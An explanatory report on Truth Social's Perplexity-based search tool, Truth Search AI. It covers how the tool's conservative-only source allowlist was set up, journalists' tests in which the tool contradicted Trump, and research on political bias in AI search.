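# Truth Social's AI search tool and its contradictions of Donald Trump

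## What Truth Search AI is and who runs it

Truth Search AI is a question-answering tool on Truth Social, the social media platform of US President Donald Trump's media company, Trump Media and Technology Group (Trump Media). The tool uses search technology from the AI firm Perplexity, and Trump Media opened a public test of it on 6 August 2025. Reporters who tried it found that it cited almost only conservative outlets but still contradicted Trump on prices, tariffs, the 2020 election and the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The episode amounts to a small, unplanned test of how far a chatbot's owner can set its politics by choosing its sources.

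### Truth Social and its owner

Trump started Truth Social after Twitter and Facebook banned him following the Capitol attack. Both platforms have since let him back. Truth Social went live in February 2022 and works much as Twitter did, with users writing short posts and sharing those of others. In *‘Hear it here first’*, the Associated Press reporter Condon (2026) described it as having turned from a "free speech" forum into something like a second White House press office, where people look for the president's news on war, tariffs and the central bank. Trump has 13 million followers there, and his eldest son, Donald Trump Jr., has the second most, with 7.5 million.

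Truth Social has a small audience for a platform with that much political weight. Estimates from early 2025 put it at 6.3 million monthly users. In *Going Nuclear* (2026), an article for the Columbia Journalism Review, Jem Bartholomew cited web traffic figures from Similarweb. The Truth Social website had 22.5 million visits in March 2026, lasting less than four minutes on average, while X, formerly Twitter, had 4.4 billion, averaging thirteen minutes. These figures leave out the phone apps, but Truth Search AI started on the website alone, so they give a fair idea of how few people were ever able to use it.

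Trump is Trump Media's largest shareholder but does not own a majority. His revocable trust owned about 41% of the shares at the end of April 2026, according to Mediaite's *Trump Media Lost More Than $400 Million Last Quarter*, and Bartholomew reported that his eldest son controls the trust. Kevin McGurn, the interim chief executive, said on Trump Media's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that management and the board make the company's operating decisions. Coverage of the launch contains no public evidence that Trump himself was involved in any choice about how the search tool works.

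### The launch, and what the company promised

On 16 July 2025, three weeks before the launch, Trump Media (2025) announced that it had applied for trademarks on "Truth Social AI" and "Truth Social AI Search", for an AI function that would appear on the web and in the iOS and Android apps. The product launched in August as Truth Search AI. In the launch press release, Trump Media (2025) said that it was available on the web version of Truth Social and that public testing on the phone apps would follow "in the near future".

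Devin Nunes, then chief executive and chairman, said in the release that the tool would make Truth Social "an even more vital element in the Patriot Economy". He also said the company would "robustly refine and expand" the search function as users gave feedback. Nunes is a former Republican congressman, and at the time he also chaired the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, according to 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity*. Dmitry Shevelenko, chief business officer of the company's partner, Perplexity, said that Perplexity's AI delivers "direct, reliable answers with transparent citations".

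Neither man promised that the answers would agree with Trump or even have a conservative slant. The political language in the two press releases refers to the platform rather than the search tool. In the July announcement, Nunes applied the phrase "non-woke news" to Truth Social as a whole, which he hoped to build into a "one-stop-shop" for information, news and entertainment. The "Patriot Economy" line is also about the platform's place in a market.

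Outside observers attributed a political purpose to the tool. Bartholomew judged that the likely aim was "a right-wing alternative to the AI giants of Silicon Valley", a reasonable guess given that the company's streaming service sells "non-woke movies" to subscribers of a "Patriot Package". Engadget's *Trump's Truth Social launches AI search powered by Perplexity* suggested a more ordinary motive, keeping up with Grok, the chatbot on X. Either may be right. If Trump Media set out to build a partisan chatbot, each contradiction of Trump was a malfunction, but a correct answer that contradicts him is consistent with how Nunes and Shevelenko described the product in public.

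Trump Media said the tool would "exponentially increase the amount of information available" to users, but Axios found on the first day that it drew on a handful of outlets. The announcement did not mention any restrictions on sources, Axios reported in *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025).

### Perplexity

Perplexity is a private company in San Francisco. Aravind Srinivas and three other engineers founded it in August 2022 and launched its search product that December. In the August 2025 release, the company said it received more than 150 million questions a week, over six times as many as the visits to Truth Social's website in all of March 2026. Investors valued it at $14 billion in mid-2025 and at about $20 billion a few months later.

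Perplexity's backers include Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, the chipmaker Nvidia and 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. The president's eldest son is therefore connected to both Perplexity and Trump Media, though nothing in the launch coverage suggests that the connection shaped the product.

Perplexity already had a poor reputation among publishers when it made the deal. Engadget cited repeated accusations of copyright infringement, plagiarism and covertly copying websites, and 404 Media called it the country's "most disreputable" AI company. The New York Post and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, have sued Perplexity, and CNN did so in May 2026. Perplexity has rejected such claims, arguing in the CNN case that nobody can copyright facts.

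Trump Media, which had $3.7 million in revenue in 2025, presumably used Perplexity to save money. Engadget observed that Truth Social gained an AI feature without the expense of building one. A Perplexity spokesperson told Axios that Truth Social was a customer of its API, which lets other companies' software use Perplexity's, and that tens of thousands of other developers use it in the same way. Perplexity sells search-based answers through an API named Sonar, which is also the name of the family of language models behind it. Perplexity developed those models from Llama 3.3, a model that Meta had released for others to build on. Trump Media did not name the model behind Truth Search AI in its launch announcement.

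### How an answer engine handles a question

Perplexity describes itself as an "answer engine", meaning a tool that searches the web, passes the pages it finds to a language model and returns a written answer with links. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. The web search supplies information the model did not learn in training, including information about later events.

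In the spring of 2026, Bartholomew asked Truth Search AI, "What's the latest news on the Iran war?" A model whose training ended before the war began could not answer this on its own. An answer engine handles such a question roughly as follows.

1. The user types the question. The platform's software sends it through the API, along with any settings the platform has chosen.
2. The answer engine turns the question into one or more web searches and runs them, within whatever limits on websites those settings impose.
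3. It ranks the pages that come back, keeps a small number, and places passages from them in the language model's input, next to the question and any standing instructions.
4. The model writes the answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything in that input.
5. The software attaches links to the pages, and the platform displays the answer.

The output of the fourth step depends on the model's training as well as the retrieved passages. Training affects how the model weighs one passage against another, what background it adds, and how it words a point when the passages have vague or missing information. The links identify pages that the search found, but they don't prove where a given sentence came from, because a model can write something that none of those pages contains. Dow Jones and the New York Post alleged in their lawsuit that Perplexity had credited their articles with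 quotations that did not appear in them.

The company that puts such a tool in front of the public, the operator, can intervene at several points:

- Sources. The operator can supply an allowlist, which names the only websites the engine may search, or a denylist, which names those it must leave out. This takes effect before the model has written a word.
- System prompt. These are standing instructions that the model receives ahead of every user's question. They can set the tone and length of answers, and they can also direct the model to favor a viewpoint or to treat a disputed claim as settled.
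- Choice of model. Models from different developers have had different training, and they answer differently when given the same pages. An operator that owns its model can go further and retrain it.
- Refusals. The operator can block questions on a subject before they reach the model, or instruct the model to decline them.

These interventions differ in depth. Restricting the sources changes the material the model is given, but not the model itself. A system prompt directly affects what the model writes, though tendencies learned in training can counteract it. Retraining changes those tendencies, but it is expensive and requires access to the model. Refusal is the crudest of the four because it removes an unwelcome answer without supplying a welcome one.

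Truth Search AI runs on Perplexity's API. Perplexity's spokesperson told Axios that Truth Social would be responsible for any limit on sources. *Truth Social's AI search is powered by Perplexity* (2025), a TechCrunch report carried by bdtechtube, also describes Truth Social as controlling the sources. Trump Media did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

### What became of the tool

Truth Search AI was still on the site in the spring of 2026, and Bartholomew still described it as a Perplexity product. The tool kept crashing during the test. When it did answer the question about Iran, all ten of its sources were Fox News pages. This appears to be the most recent published account of anyone using the tool. It is uncertain whether it still runs in December 2026, and on whose technology.

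The company's statements from 2026 do little to clear this up. In its first-quarter results, published on 8 May, Trump Media (2026) listed features that Truth Social was developing or testing, including a sports section, boosted posts and ways to discuss prediction contracts, but not Truth Search AI. The nearest item was the continued use of artificial intelligence "to assist the platform's performance", a phrase too vague to show whether it covers the search tool. On the August earnings call, McGurn and the finance chief, Phillip Juhan, discussed streaming, vertical video and data sales in their prepared remarks but did not mention the tool. The company did not report on either occasion that the promised phone versions had arrived, and it is unclear whether they ever did. These omissions suggest that AI search was not a priority, but they are weak evidence that it was abandoned, since companies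 also say little about small products that still work.

In late April 2026, Trump Media announced the departure of Nunes, who had launched Truth Search AI, and replaced him with McGurn, who had earlier worked at the video companies Hulu and Vevo. In an October conversation with an Axios reporter, recorded in Trump Media's *Sara Fischer and Kevin McGurn Interview Transcript* (2026), McGurn said that Nunes had been thinking about returning to the world of intelligence. McGurn had been advising the company as a consultant and called the handover "a logical progression". He still held the post on an interim basis in November.

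In December 2025 Trump Media agreed to merge with TAE Technologies, a company developing nuclear fusion power, and it later proposed moving Truth Social into a separate listed company. Dina (2026), in *Trump Media drops Truth Social spinoff, keeps TAE merger*, described the proposed new owner as a shell company run by Trump allies. The partners dropped the plan on 10 June 2026. Truth Social, the streaming service Truth+ and the finance brand Truth.Fi would all stay with the parent company, according to The News International's *Trump Media drops Truth Social spin-off plan amid TAE fusion merger* (2026). However, McGurn told investors in August that the merged company would keep the flexibility to sell or split off its units.

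In a filing of 5 November, Trump Media (2026) called a shareholder vote on the merger for 14 December 2026 and said that each side's owners should own about half of the combined company. On those terms, the Trump trust's 41% stake would shrink to roughly a fifth, and Truth Social would become a media unit in a company whose largest business is fusion.

Trump Media also sells a very fast feed of posts by Trump and other prominent users through its Truth API, which opened on 1 August 2026 and is unrelated to the Perplexity API behind Truth Search AI. Condon reported that trading firms were paying between $60,000 and $100,000 a month for the feed. It brought in $1.3 million of the roughly $3 million in revenue that Trump Media reported for the third quarter, according to *The Only Thing Driving Truth Social's Revenue* (Landymore, 2026). McGurn said in August that the company was also in talks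 with developers of language models about selling them posts.

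## What reporters asked and what the tool answered

Journalists tested Truth Search AI in its first week and again three months later. Their published tests cover about thirty questions, many on the same few subjects, and nobody appears to have done a larger or more formal study. Most of the published answers contradicted Trump.

### The first week

404 Media asked one of the earliest questions, "Is Trump in the Epstein files?", referring to the government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Çelebi (2025), in *Truth Social integrates AI search powered by Perplexity*, printed a long answer. According to this answer, the released files contained no "client list" and nothing to implicate Trump in Epstein's crimes, though Trump's name did appear in guest lists and flight logs. The Verge's article *Truth Social's new AI search engine basically just pushes Fox News* presented this result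 as a sign of bias. The complaint has some merit, because 404 Media had asked whether Trump was in the files and the answer dealt mostly with whether he had committed a crime, although it did include the social contacts.

Trump would have been less pleased with other answers reported at launch. Asked about the economy, the tool described "significant headwinds", with shrinking output, rising inflation and a weakening job market. On tariffs, it answered that recent increases had "generally had a negative effect on economic growth and employment".

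The Washington Post published the longest test on 10 August 2025. Harwell (2025), in *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, took several questions from things Trump had recently said, so that each answer was in effect a fact check:

- Trump had posted that crime in Washington was "totally out of control". The tool answered that it was not, and cited "substantial declines in violent crime" through 2024 in federal figures.
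- Trump's post *Tariffs are having a huge positive impact on the Stock Market* pointed to new records "almost every day". The tool answered that "the evidence does not support the claim", and attributed the gains to other factors, such as higher corporate earnings.
- Trump had called AI one of the most important technological revolutions in history. The tool agreed, and compared AI's impact to that of the Industrial Revolution.

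Harwell also asked about older disputes. The tool called tariffs a tax on Americans, rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, and described the Trump family's cryptocurrency investments as a potential conflict of interest. It described January 6 as a violent "insurrection" linked to Trump's "baseless claims of widespread election fraud". When Harwell asked who the best president was, the tool based its answer on opinion polls and named Barack Obama as the living president the public viewed most favorably, citing a Fox News article. It added that conservative commentators had often chosen Trump.

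On Monday 11 August, Trump declared a public safety emergency in Washington. The Daily Beast then asked the tool, "Is crime in D.C. out of control?" The tool answered no, because overall and violent crime had been falling in 2024 and 2025. According to The Daily Beast's *Even Trump's Own Chatbot Is Too Woke for Him*, the tool also rejected claims that the 2020 election was stolen, that inflation under Joe Biden was the highest in American history, and that January 6 passed without widespread violence.

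Two days later, the MSNBC column *Truth Social just installed an AI chatbot that actually exposes Trump's lies* (Aleem, 2025) reported a test with more open wording. Aleem asked the tool to describe what happened at the Capitol on January 6, which Trump has called a "day of love". The answer began with "a violent breach of the U.S. Capitol by a pro‑Trump crowd", then mentioned assaults on police and hundreds of criminal cases. Aleem then asked whether "insurrection" or "coup" was an appropriate word. The tool answered that "attempted insurrection" was more appropriate because the crowd had not seized state power in the way typical of coups.

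### Trump Media's reply

The White House declined to comment on the Post's findings. Trump Media's spokeswoman, Shannon Devine, called the story "transparently asinine" and the paper's reporters "irrelevant partisan hacks". In the statement Harwell printed, she did not dispute, explain or promise to change any of the answers.

Trump Media was already suing the Post for defamation over a May 2023 article by Harwell about loans the company had taken before it went public. According to the newspaper's summary of the case, reprinted in *Trump Media Group Loses Lawsuit Against Washington Post* (Volokh, 2026), the company originally complained of nine statements, but only two remained after three rounds of motions, both about a $240,000 finder's fee.

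In May 2026 the Post published a correction saying that Trump Media had not paid the fee. On 2 July 2026, Judge Thomas Barber still threw out the company's $3.8 billion suit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge rules for the Washington Post in $3.8B defamation suit* (2026). Barber found too little evidence for a jury to conclude that the Post had acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew what it published was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Trump Media said it would consider an appeal.

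The company therefore had a grievance against Harwell, which may lead some readers to discount his story. But the Daily Beast and Aleem got answers much like his within three days, so the findings do not depend on his reporting alone.

### Three months later

The Bulwark, a news and opinion site critical of Trump, put five questions to the tool in its newsletter of 11 November 2025. The site's video editor, Jared Poland, called the results "remarkable and unexpected", according to Raw Story's *'Remarkable': Analysts gobsmacked as Trump's own platform brutally fact-checks him*, although the Post had reported much the same in August. The table below shortens the questions and answers reproduced in Mediaite's *Truth Social's New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs*. Trump's claims in the last column come from Raw Story, The Independent's *Trump's own Truth Social AI tool is calling BS on his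 claims*, The New Republic's *Trump's Truth Social AI Chatbot Is Hilariously Backfiring* and, on prices, Trump's post of 22 August 2025.

| The Bulwark's question | Truth Search AI's answer | Trump's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Do Trump's tariffs cost the American people money? | Yes. US importers pay them and "largely pass on" the cost | Tariffs "cost Americans nothing" |
| Did Trump lie about the 2020 election being "rigged" and "stolen"? | Yes. Courts, Trump's own advisers and official investigations found no evidence of it | The election was rigged and stolen |
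| Did people storm the Capitol because of Trump? | Yes. His false fraud claims and pressure campaign mobilized the crowd | He did not cause the attack |
| How many wars has Trump ended since taking office in 2025? | None. There is "no verified instance" of his "formally ending a war" | He "solved" eight wars |
| Have grocery prices gone down since he took office? | No. They have "continued to rise modestly on net" | "Prices generally are DOWN" |

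The Bulwark's question about the Capitol gave the wrong year, 2020, and the answer used the right one, 2021.

The Daily Beast then ran a second test, described in *Trump Brutally Fact-Checked by His Own Company's New AI Tool*. It asked the tool whether there was widespread voter fraud in 2020 (no), whether Trump had "explicitly lied" about the election (yes), and whether groceries had become cheaper in his second term (no, not "broadly"). It also repeated The Bulwark's question about tariffs and got a similar answer.

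Trump Media knew by 10 August at the latest that its search tool was contradicting Trump, because Devine had replied to a story about it. Nunes had promised to refine the tool as feedback came in. Three months later, in November, the answers on tariffs, the election and January 6 were the same in substance, so any changes the company had made had not brought them into line with Trump. It is unclear whether the company had tried to do this, since leaving a small test product alone would have produced the same result.

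### How firm the contradictions are

Some of these answers are more certain than others, though news reports tended to list them all together as fact checks. Some concern a settled record or measured data, while others depend on a judgement that informed people could reasonably dispute.

Courts, election officials of both parties and the Justice Department looked for fraud that could have changed the outcome of the 2020 election and found none, as the tool answered in November. Whether Trump *lied* about the result is a harder question, since a lie requires knowing that the claim is false. The tool addressed this in its answer to the Daily Beast, which said that Trump's campaign, White House staff and Justice Department had all told him the allegations were false. In November 2025, however, a federal appeals court dismissed Trump's suit against CNN over the phrase "Big Lie", holding that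 it was protected opinion and not a false statement of fact, according to Rothschild in *Federal Appeals Court Dismisses Trump's Defamation Suit Against CNN*.

The tool's answers on January 6 also mix fact and judgement. It is a matter of record that a pro-Trump crowd broke into the Capitol and assaulted police officers. Saying that the crowd did so "because of" Trump, or that the attack was an insurrection, requires interpreting those facts, even if the evidence for that interpretation is strong.

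Readers can check the tool's answers on grocery prices and crime against published figures, but the answers are only as reliable as those figures. The figures for crime in Washington available in August 2025 supported the tool. Axios' *Trump's D.C. crime claims don't match the data* (2025) cited a Justice Department statement that crime had fallen 35% in 2024 to a 30-year low, and city police figures showing violent crime down another 26% so far in 2025. The administration accused the police of falsifying the data, but experts told FactCheck.org, in *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), that violent crime had declined and that the murder figures in particular were "very reliable".

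Later investigations weakened confidence in the rest of the figures. In December 2025, a Republican-led House committee concluded that the police chief had pressured subordinates to lower the crime rate artificially, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The US attorney's office separately found that police had misclassified a significant number of reports, though neither inquiry led to charges. The city's inspector general then reviewed data from 2015 to 2025 and found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of internal controls but reported no fraud, according to Newsday (2026). The direction of the trend still looks right, mainly because murder figures are hard to fake, but its size is now less certain than the tool's answers implied. Police statistics also cannot measure whether crime is "out of control".

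The tariff answers combine fact and judgement. Importers pay the duty by law, but economists have to estimate how much of it importers pass on to customers, and "largely" is a fair word for an estimate. The answer about the stock market is weaker, because share prices rise for many reasons at once and nobody can observe how much each one contributed.

The tool's answer about wars, "none", is the most open to dispute because its explanation depends on the word "formally", and Trump has mostly claimed something looser. In a post on 22 November 2025, he wrote that he had "stopped" five of eight wars by threatening tariffs. A ceasefire can stop the fighting without formally ending a war, so the answer and the claim could both be true of the same conflict. A more useful answer would have gone through the eight conflicts one by one.

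The cryptocurrency answer is also a judgement, though a modest one, since it described only a *potential* conflict of interest. Facts can't settle who the best president is. The tool instead answered a question about who is most popular, which polls can measure, and mentioned that other people would choose differently. That answer hardly contradicts Trump.

### Limits of the tests

Reporters asked these questions because the answers might embarrass Trump, which is a reasonable way to look for a story but doesn't show how often the tool contradicts him in ordinary use. AI companies make this objection to press tests in general, though Devine did not make it here. When NPR and NewsGuard, a firm that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on foreign propaganda in 2026, one company's spokesman called their queries "rare" and unrepresentative and said some of the answers had since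 been updated, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

Much of the wording was leading. "Did Donald Trump lie" invites a yes, and chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. But that tendency cannot explain all the results. The tool answered yes when a yes went against Trump, as on tariffs and January 6, but no when a yes would have supported him, as on grocery prices and crime. It also contradicted Trump's account of January 6 when Aleem asked it only to describe what happened that day.

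Yes-or-no questions and editing probably both made the answers sound blunter. The New Republic said it had "edited down for length" The Bulwark's answers, and the one on groceries began with "Short answer". Any qualifications further down did not reach most readers. The Daily Beast and the German broadcaster DW showed screenshots of individual answers, but none of the outlets appears to have published full logs of its sessions.

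Apparently, none of the reporters asked the same question many times. This is a gap because a language model can word its answer differently each time, and the search behind it can return different pages. The closest they came was a question about crime in Washington, which three outlets asked in slightly different words during the same month. The Post and the Daily Beast got a plain no. DW asked, "Is crime out of control in Washington, D.C.?" and got a gentler reply, which began with the "severe crime peak" of 2023, then described the decline since and called Trump's phrase an overstatement. The substance was the same in all three answers, but DW's alone would have made a much less striking headline.

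## The restricted sources, and why they did not change the answers

Reporters also checked which websites Truth Search AI cited beneath its answers.

### What the source tests found

Axios ran the only published test that included a comparison. Its reporter asked Truth Search AI and Perplexity's free public website the same seven questions at roughly the same time, while logged in to Truth Social but not to Perplexity. Six questions were political, including why Trump was impeached and whether Hillary Clinton was ever charged with a crime. The other was whether the new *Naked Gun* film was good.

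The two tools gave similar answers in most cases but had no sources in common. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven answers on Truth Social. The other links went to Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Perplexity's own site used a wider range of sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit, YouTube, NPR, Esquire and Politico. Fox News was the main source on Truth Social even for the film question, so the restriction seems to have covered every subject, not only politics.

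Seven questions is a small sample, and a reporter's reading is a loose measure of how similar the answers are. The public website may also use a different model or different instructions from the API, so the sources may not have been the only difference.

The gap between Truth Search AI's sources and Perplexity's usual ones is still too wide to be chance. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed about 24,000 conversations with search tools from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025, shortly before Truth Search AI opened. Yang sorted news sites by the party registration of the Twitter users who shared them. Of the news links in answers from Perplexity's models, 72.8% went to center outlets, 23.6% to left-leaning ones and 1.2% to right-leaning ones. Most of those conversations were not about politics, but a difference in subject could hardly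 explain why nearly all of Truth Search AI's sources were right-leaning.

Other tests made no comparison but had similar results. When The Verge asked, "Are Trump's tariffs improving the economy?", the tool answered that the tariffs had "not improved the overall U.S. economy" and had a net negative effect, though some sectors benefited. Below the answer were five links, all to Fox Business, according to *Truth Social’s new AI search engine basically just pushes Fox News*. WIRED ran dozens of queries and found that the tool drew on seven outlets in total. AlterNet's *'Out of place'* reports that Aleem's column described the sources as almost always right-wing, unlike Grok's. The following spring, Bartholomew got ten Fox News links for the Columbia Journalism Review, which suggests that the restriction was still in place, although the links came from a single query.

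The outlets other than WIRED that tested the tool named Fox News, Fox Business, the Washington Times, the Epoch Times, The Federalist, Newsmax and the Washington Examiner as sources. Only The Daily Beast named the Examiner, and only The Verge named The Federalist. Each reporter saw only the sources that a few questions brought up, so the full list is probably longer. WIRED's test turned up a government health report, which doesn't fit well with any list of conservative media.

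### How source selection works

Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, attributed the pattern to a feature called source selection. Axios reported that customers often asked for the feature, which was part of Sonar from the start. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches Sonar API for building applications with search capabilities* (2025) listed it among the few settings customers could adjust, along with two that affect how varied and repetitive the model's wording is.

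TanStack's *Perplexity Search*, a guide for software developers, explains how the filter works in a sister product, Perplexity's Search API, which returns ranked pages without a written answer. With the query, the developer sends either an allowlist or a denylist, but not both, of up to 20 entries. An entry can be a whole site, part of a site, or a domain ending such as ".gov". Sonar's limits may differ in detail.

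If Sonar's limit is similar, Trump Media must have used an allowlist. A denylist of 20 entries could remove the New York Times, CNN and 18 others, but hundreds of center and left-leaning outlets would remain, and some would have appeared in the tests. An allowlist of 20 could hold every outlet that reporters named. It could also explain the health report, since a single ".gov" entry would admit every federal agency. The ".gov" entry is a guess, and a filter that sometimes lets other pages through would produce the same result.

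Source selection limits which pages the model can use without changing the model itself. It does not rank those pages, so the dominance of Fox News does not necessarily mean that Trump Media favored it over the Washington Times. Fox may publish more pages that match a typical question. The filter also treats news reports and opinion columns on the same site alike, unless the customer lists only part of that site.

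### Perplexity's part in it

Dwyer first told Harwell that Truth Social "had used" source selection, though Perplexity did not know which websites it had chosen. "This is their choice for their audience," he said. He later changed his statement to say that Truth Social had probably used source selection, explaining that Perplexity does not see or control what a developer does with its API.

The correction matters because Dwyer's first statement was the closest anyone has come to confirming an allowlist, and Trump Media has never published a list of sources. The remaining evidence is the pattern of links, which is strong, and a supplier's informed guess.

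Dwyer's claim that Perplexity does not see its customers' settings may mean that the company has a policy of not looking at them. In the request format that TanStack documents, the customer sends the list of sites to Perplexity's servers with each query, because Perplexity's software has to apply it. If Truth Social used the built-in filter, the list passed through Perplexity's systems every time someone asked a question. A policy of not looking at such data would be a reasonable protection for customers, but no technical barrier would stop Perplexity from looking.

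One could fairly object that Perplexity shares responsibility for the tool, because its name is on the product and its chief business officer vouched for the answers and citations in the launch announcement. A reader who saw that promise could check each link but could not have known that the search had excluded most of the press.

Links alone are a weak safeguard because few people seem to consider them when judging an answer. Yang examined 1,534 cases in which users compared two AI answers that both cited news and picked the better one. Their choices had no statistically significant association with the political leaning or quality of the cited outlets, but users tended to prefer longer answers.

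Perplexity should have disclosed that the operator had limited the sources in a product that Perplexity helped to promote. One line would have been enough. There are still good reasons not to make Perplexity police its customers' choices. Many developers have good reasons to limit sources. For example, a legal research tool might search only court websites. A supplier that approved or rejected each customer's list would also be making political judgements of its own, on a much larger scale than Trump Media.

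### Why the answers stayed the same

The simplest explanation is that conservative outlets report many of the same facts as other outlets, including polls, court rulings and inflation figures. For example, the tool based its answer about Barack Obama's popularity on a Fox News article from shortly after Trump's second inauguration. David Karpf, a professor of political communication at George Washington University, told Harwell that people in power can assert that yesterday's truth no longer holds, but they cannot change the things others said in earlier years "that are archived somewhere".

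*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much neutral reporting right-leaning outlets publish. The study used a language model to rate the slant of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. Five right-leaning outlets, including Fox News and One America News, supplied 4,202 of them. Only 2,477 articles in the whole collection were rated right-leaning, so at least 1,725 of the five outlets' articles (41%) were not. The five also included the Wall Street Journal and the libertarian magazine Reason, which are milder than most of Truth Search AI's sources, so the share for Fox News alone may be lower.

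The model may also remove some of its sources' slant as it writes. Xia and colleagues had three AI browsers summarize every article. On average, 33.3% of right-leaning articles and 28.3% of left-leaning ones received less slanted summaries. The effect was weakest in Comet, Perplexity's browser, at 19% for right-leaning articles and 21% for left-leaning ones. If Truth Search AI behaves like Comet, about four in five summaries of slanted articles would keep the slant. This effect could make an answer milder, but it is too weak to turn a pro-Trump article into a contradiction of Trump.

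On average, 14.3% of the sentences in Comet's summaries also included something the researchers could not verify against the article, and another 2.4% contradicted it. Across the three browsers, most such errors came from loose wording or added background, and the added background tended to be accurate. This fits the other main explanation for the unchanged answers, that the model had information about January 6, the 2020 election and the economics of tariffs from its training and used it whatever the search returned.

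The New Republic's *AI Doesn’t Spout MAGA Propaganda. No Wonder Donald Trump Hates It* gave the bluntest version of this explanation, arguing that AI draws on vast datasets and is therefore "biased toward reality". A large dataset doesn't guarantee truth, since it contains popular errors as well as facts. But when a model has been trained on thousands of accounts of the same event, five more are unlikely to change its answer.

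The closest controlled test is He, Horne and Nevo's *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026). They built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and limited one's news searches to left-leaning outlets and the other's to right-leaning outlets, such as Fox News, Newsmax and Breitbart. They also instructed each model to express the matching ideology, which Trump Media does not appear to have done. In two experiments, 705 Americans used the chatbots to check political headlines from a set of 132, half of them false.

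| Chatbot | False headlines labeled correctly | True headlines labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning sources and instructions | 90–91% | 88–91% |
| Right-leaning sources and instructions | 85–91% | 80–86% |

The right-leaning chatbot did slightly worse but still got most headlines right. This is good evidence that partisan sources, even combined with partisan instructions, need not produce partisan verdicts. The evidence has one serious weakness as a guide to Truth Search AI, because He and colleagues told both chatbots to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and they acknowledge that this helped the chatbots reach correct verdicts. No reporter found a fact-checking site among Truth Search AI's sources.

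The answers make a hidden instruction to agree with Trump unlikely. Such an instruction would probably have affected answers about the 2020 election or tariffs, but the tool contradicted Trump on those subjects in August and again in November. Trump Media could still have given milder instructions, about tone or length for example, that left no trace in the published answers.

The links also suggest that Trump Media limited the search itself rather than just asking the model to prefer certain outlets. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave models a list of ten outlets to cite. ChatGPT went outside the list for 24.9% of its citations and Claude for 62.5%, though these figures seem to include answers with no source. When they kept to the list, both models clearly favored the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN over Fox News and the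 New York Post. Truth Search AI rarely cited outlets outside its own list, as one would expect if the other pages never reached the model.

### The argument that the model leans left

Conservatives can read the same evidence as proof that the language model itself is biased, whatever sources it searches. *IssueBench* (2025) compared what language models wrote on 20 political issues with the positions of Democratic and Republican voters, and found that every model tested leaned toward the Democrats. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) surveys many studies with similar results, including some in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible than right-leaning ones. According to that paper, training models to follow their developers' standards of good behavior unavoidably produces this lean.

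AI search adds its own political lean. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search tools, including Perplexity, and through Google and Bing. Each of the eight used sources that leaned left on average. In the browser study, summaries toned down 41.2% of articles favorable to Republicans but only 22.6% of articles hostile to them. For Comet, the figures were 31% and 20%.

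On this view, Trump Media corrected the sources but not the bias in the model. The model would then have interpreted conservative journalism with a liberal bias, and the Fox News links would have given its conclusions undeserved credibility with Truth Social's users. If the argument is right, the model should give similar answers even when its sources change, and Axios did get similar answers from two sets of sources with no overlap.

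This is a serious argument, and it probably partly explains the answers that depended on judgement, such as the choice of the word "insurrection". It explains much less about the answers on grocery prices or on what the courts found in 2020, because a neutral model with the same information would have to give the same answers.

Some of the evidence is also weaker than it appears. *IssueBench* measured positions on issues, not accuracy about events, and could not determine what caused the lean. Xia and colleagues suspect that the gap between pro-Republican and anti-Republican articles arose because writers express praise and hostility differently. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used neutral questions about elections, which are closer to ordinary searches than opinion surveys. It found "central-leaning" answers and refusals from language models, with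 smaller differences in the United States than elsewhere.

A tool that prefers reliable outlets may also cite few conservative ones. Perplexity cited the highest share of highly credible sources among the four assistants tested in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025). A conservative could reply that the organizations that rate credibility also have a political lean. Zhang and colleagues found that AI search tools as a group did not cite more credible sources than Google and Bing, so source quality explains at most part of the lean in citations.

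### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The published tests cannot show how much of each answer came from the articles and how much from the model's training, because on most of the questions both would have led to the same answer. An experimenter could find out by asking one model the same questions with the conservative allowlist, with unrestricted search, and with search turned off, while keeping its instructions fixed. Each question would need perhaps 20 repetitions, and raters from both parties should score the answers without knowing which search setting produced them.

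If the model contradicted Trump just as often with search off, its training would be enough to explain the results. If it became vague or wrong without search but contradicted Trump when limited to conservative outlets, the facts must have come from those outlets. Comparing its answers under the allowlist with its answers under unrestricted search would show how much the choice of sources matters. Scoring factual and judgement questions separately would test the conservative argument. Some questions should be about events after the model's training ended, since it could not answer those from memory.

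Outsiders could run most of this experiment without Trump Media's help by using the outlets that reporters identified in place of its list. With 60 questions, the two search conditions would need 2,400 answers. SiliconANGLE reported that Sonar launched at $5 per 1,000 searches. At that price, the answers would cost $12 plus a charge for the text, if each counts as one search. The condition without search is harder to set up. If Perplexity does not let customers turn search off, the experimenter would have to use the Llama model that Sonar is based on, which would leave out the effect of Perplexity's further training.

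A fourth condition would test the model's training against its sources. The experimenter would supply only articles that support Trump's version of a disputed fact, such as opinion columns arguing that the 2020 election was stolen. If the model repeated that claim, Trump Media could have gotten answers that agreed with Trump by choosing pages more narrowly than it did with its list of conservative news sites. If the model still answered that courts had found no such fraud, the company would have to change the model or its instructions to get those answers.

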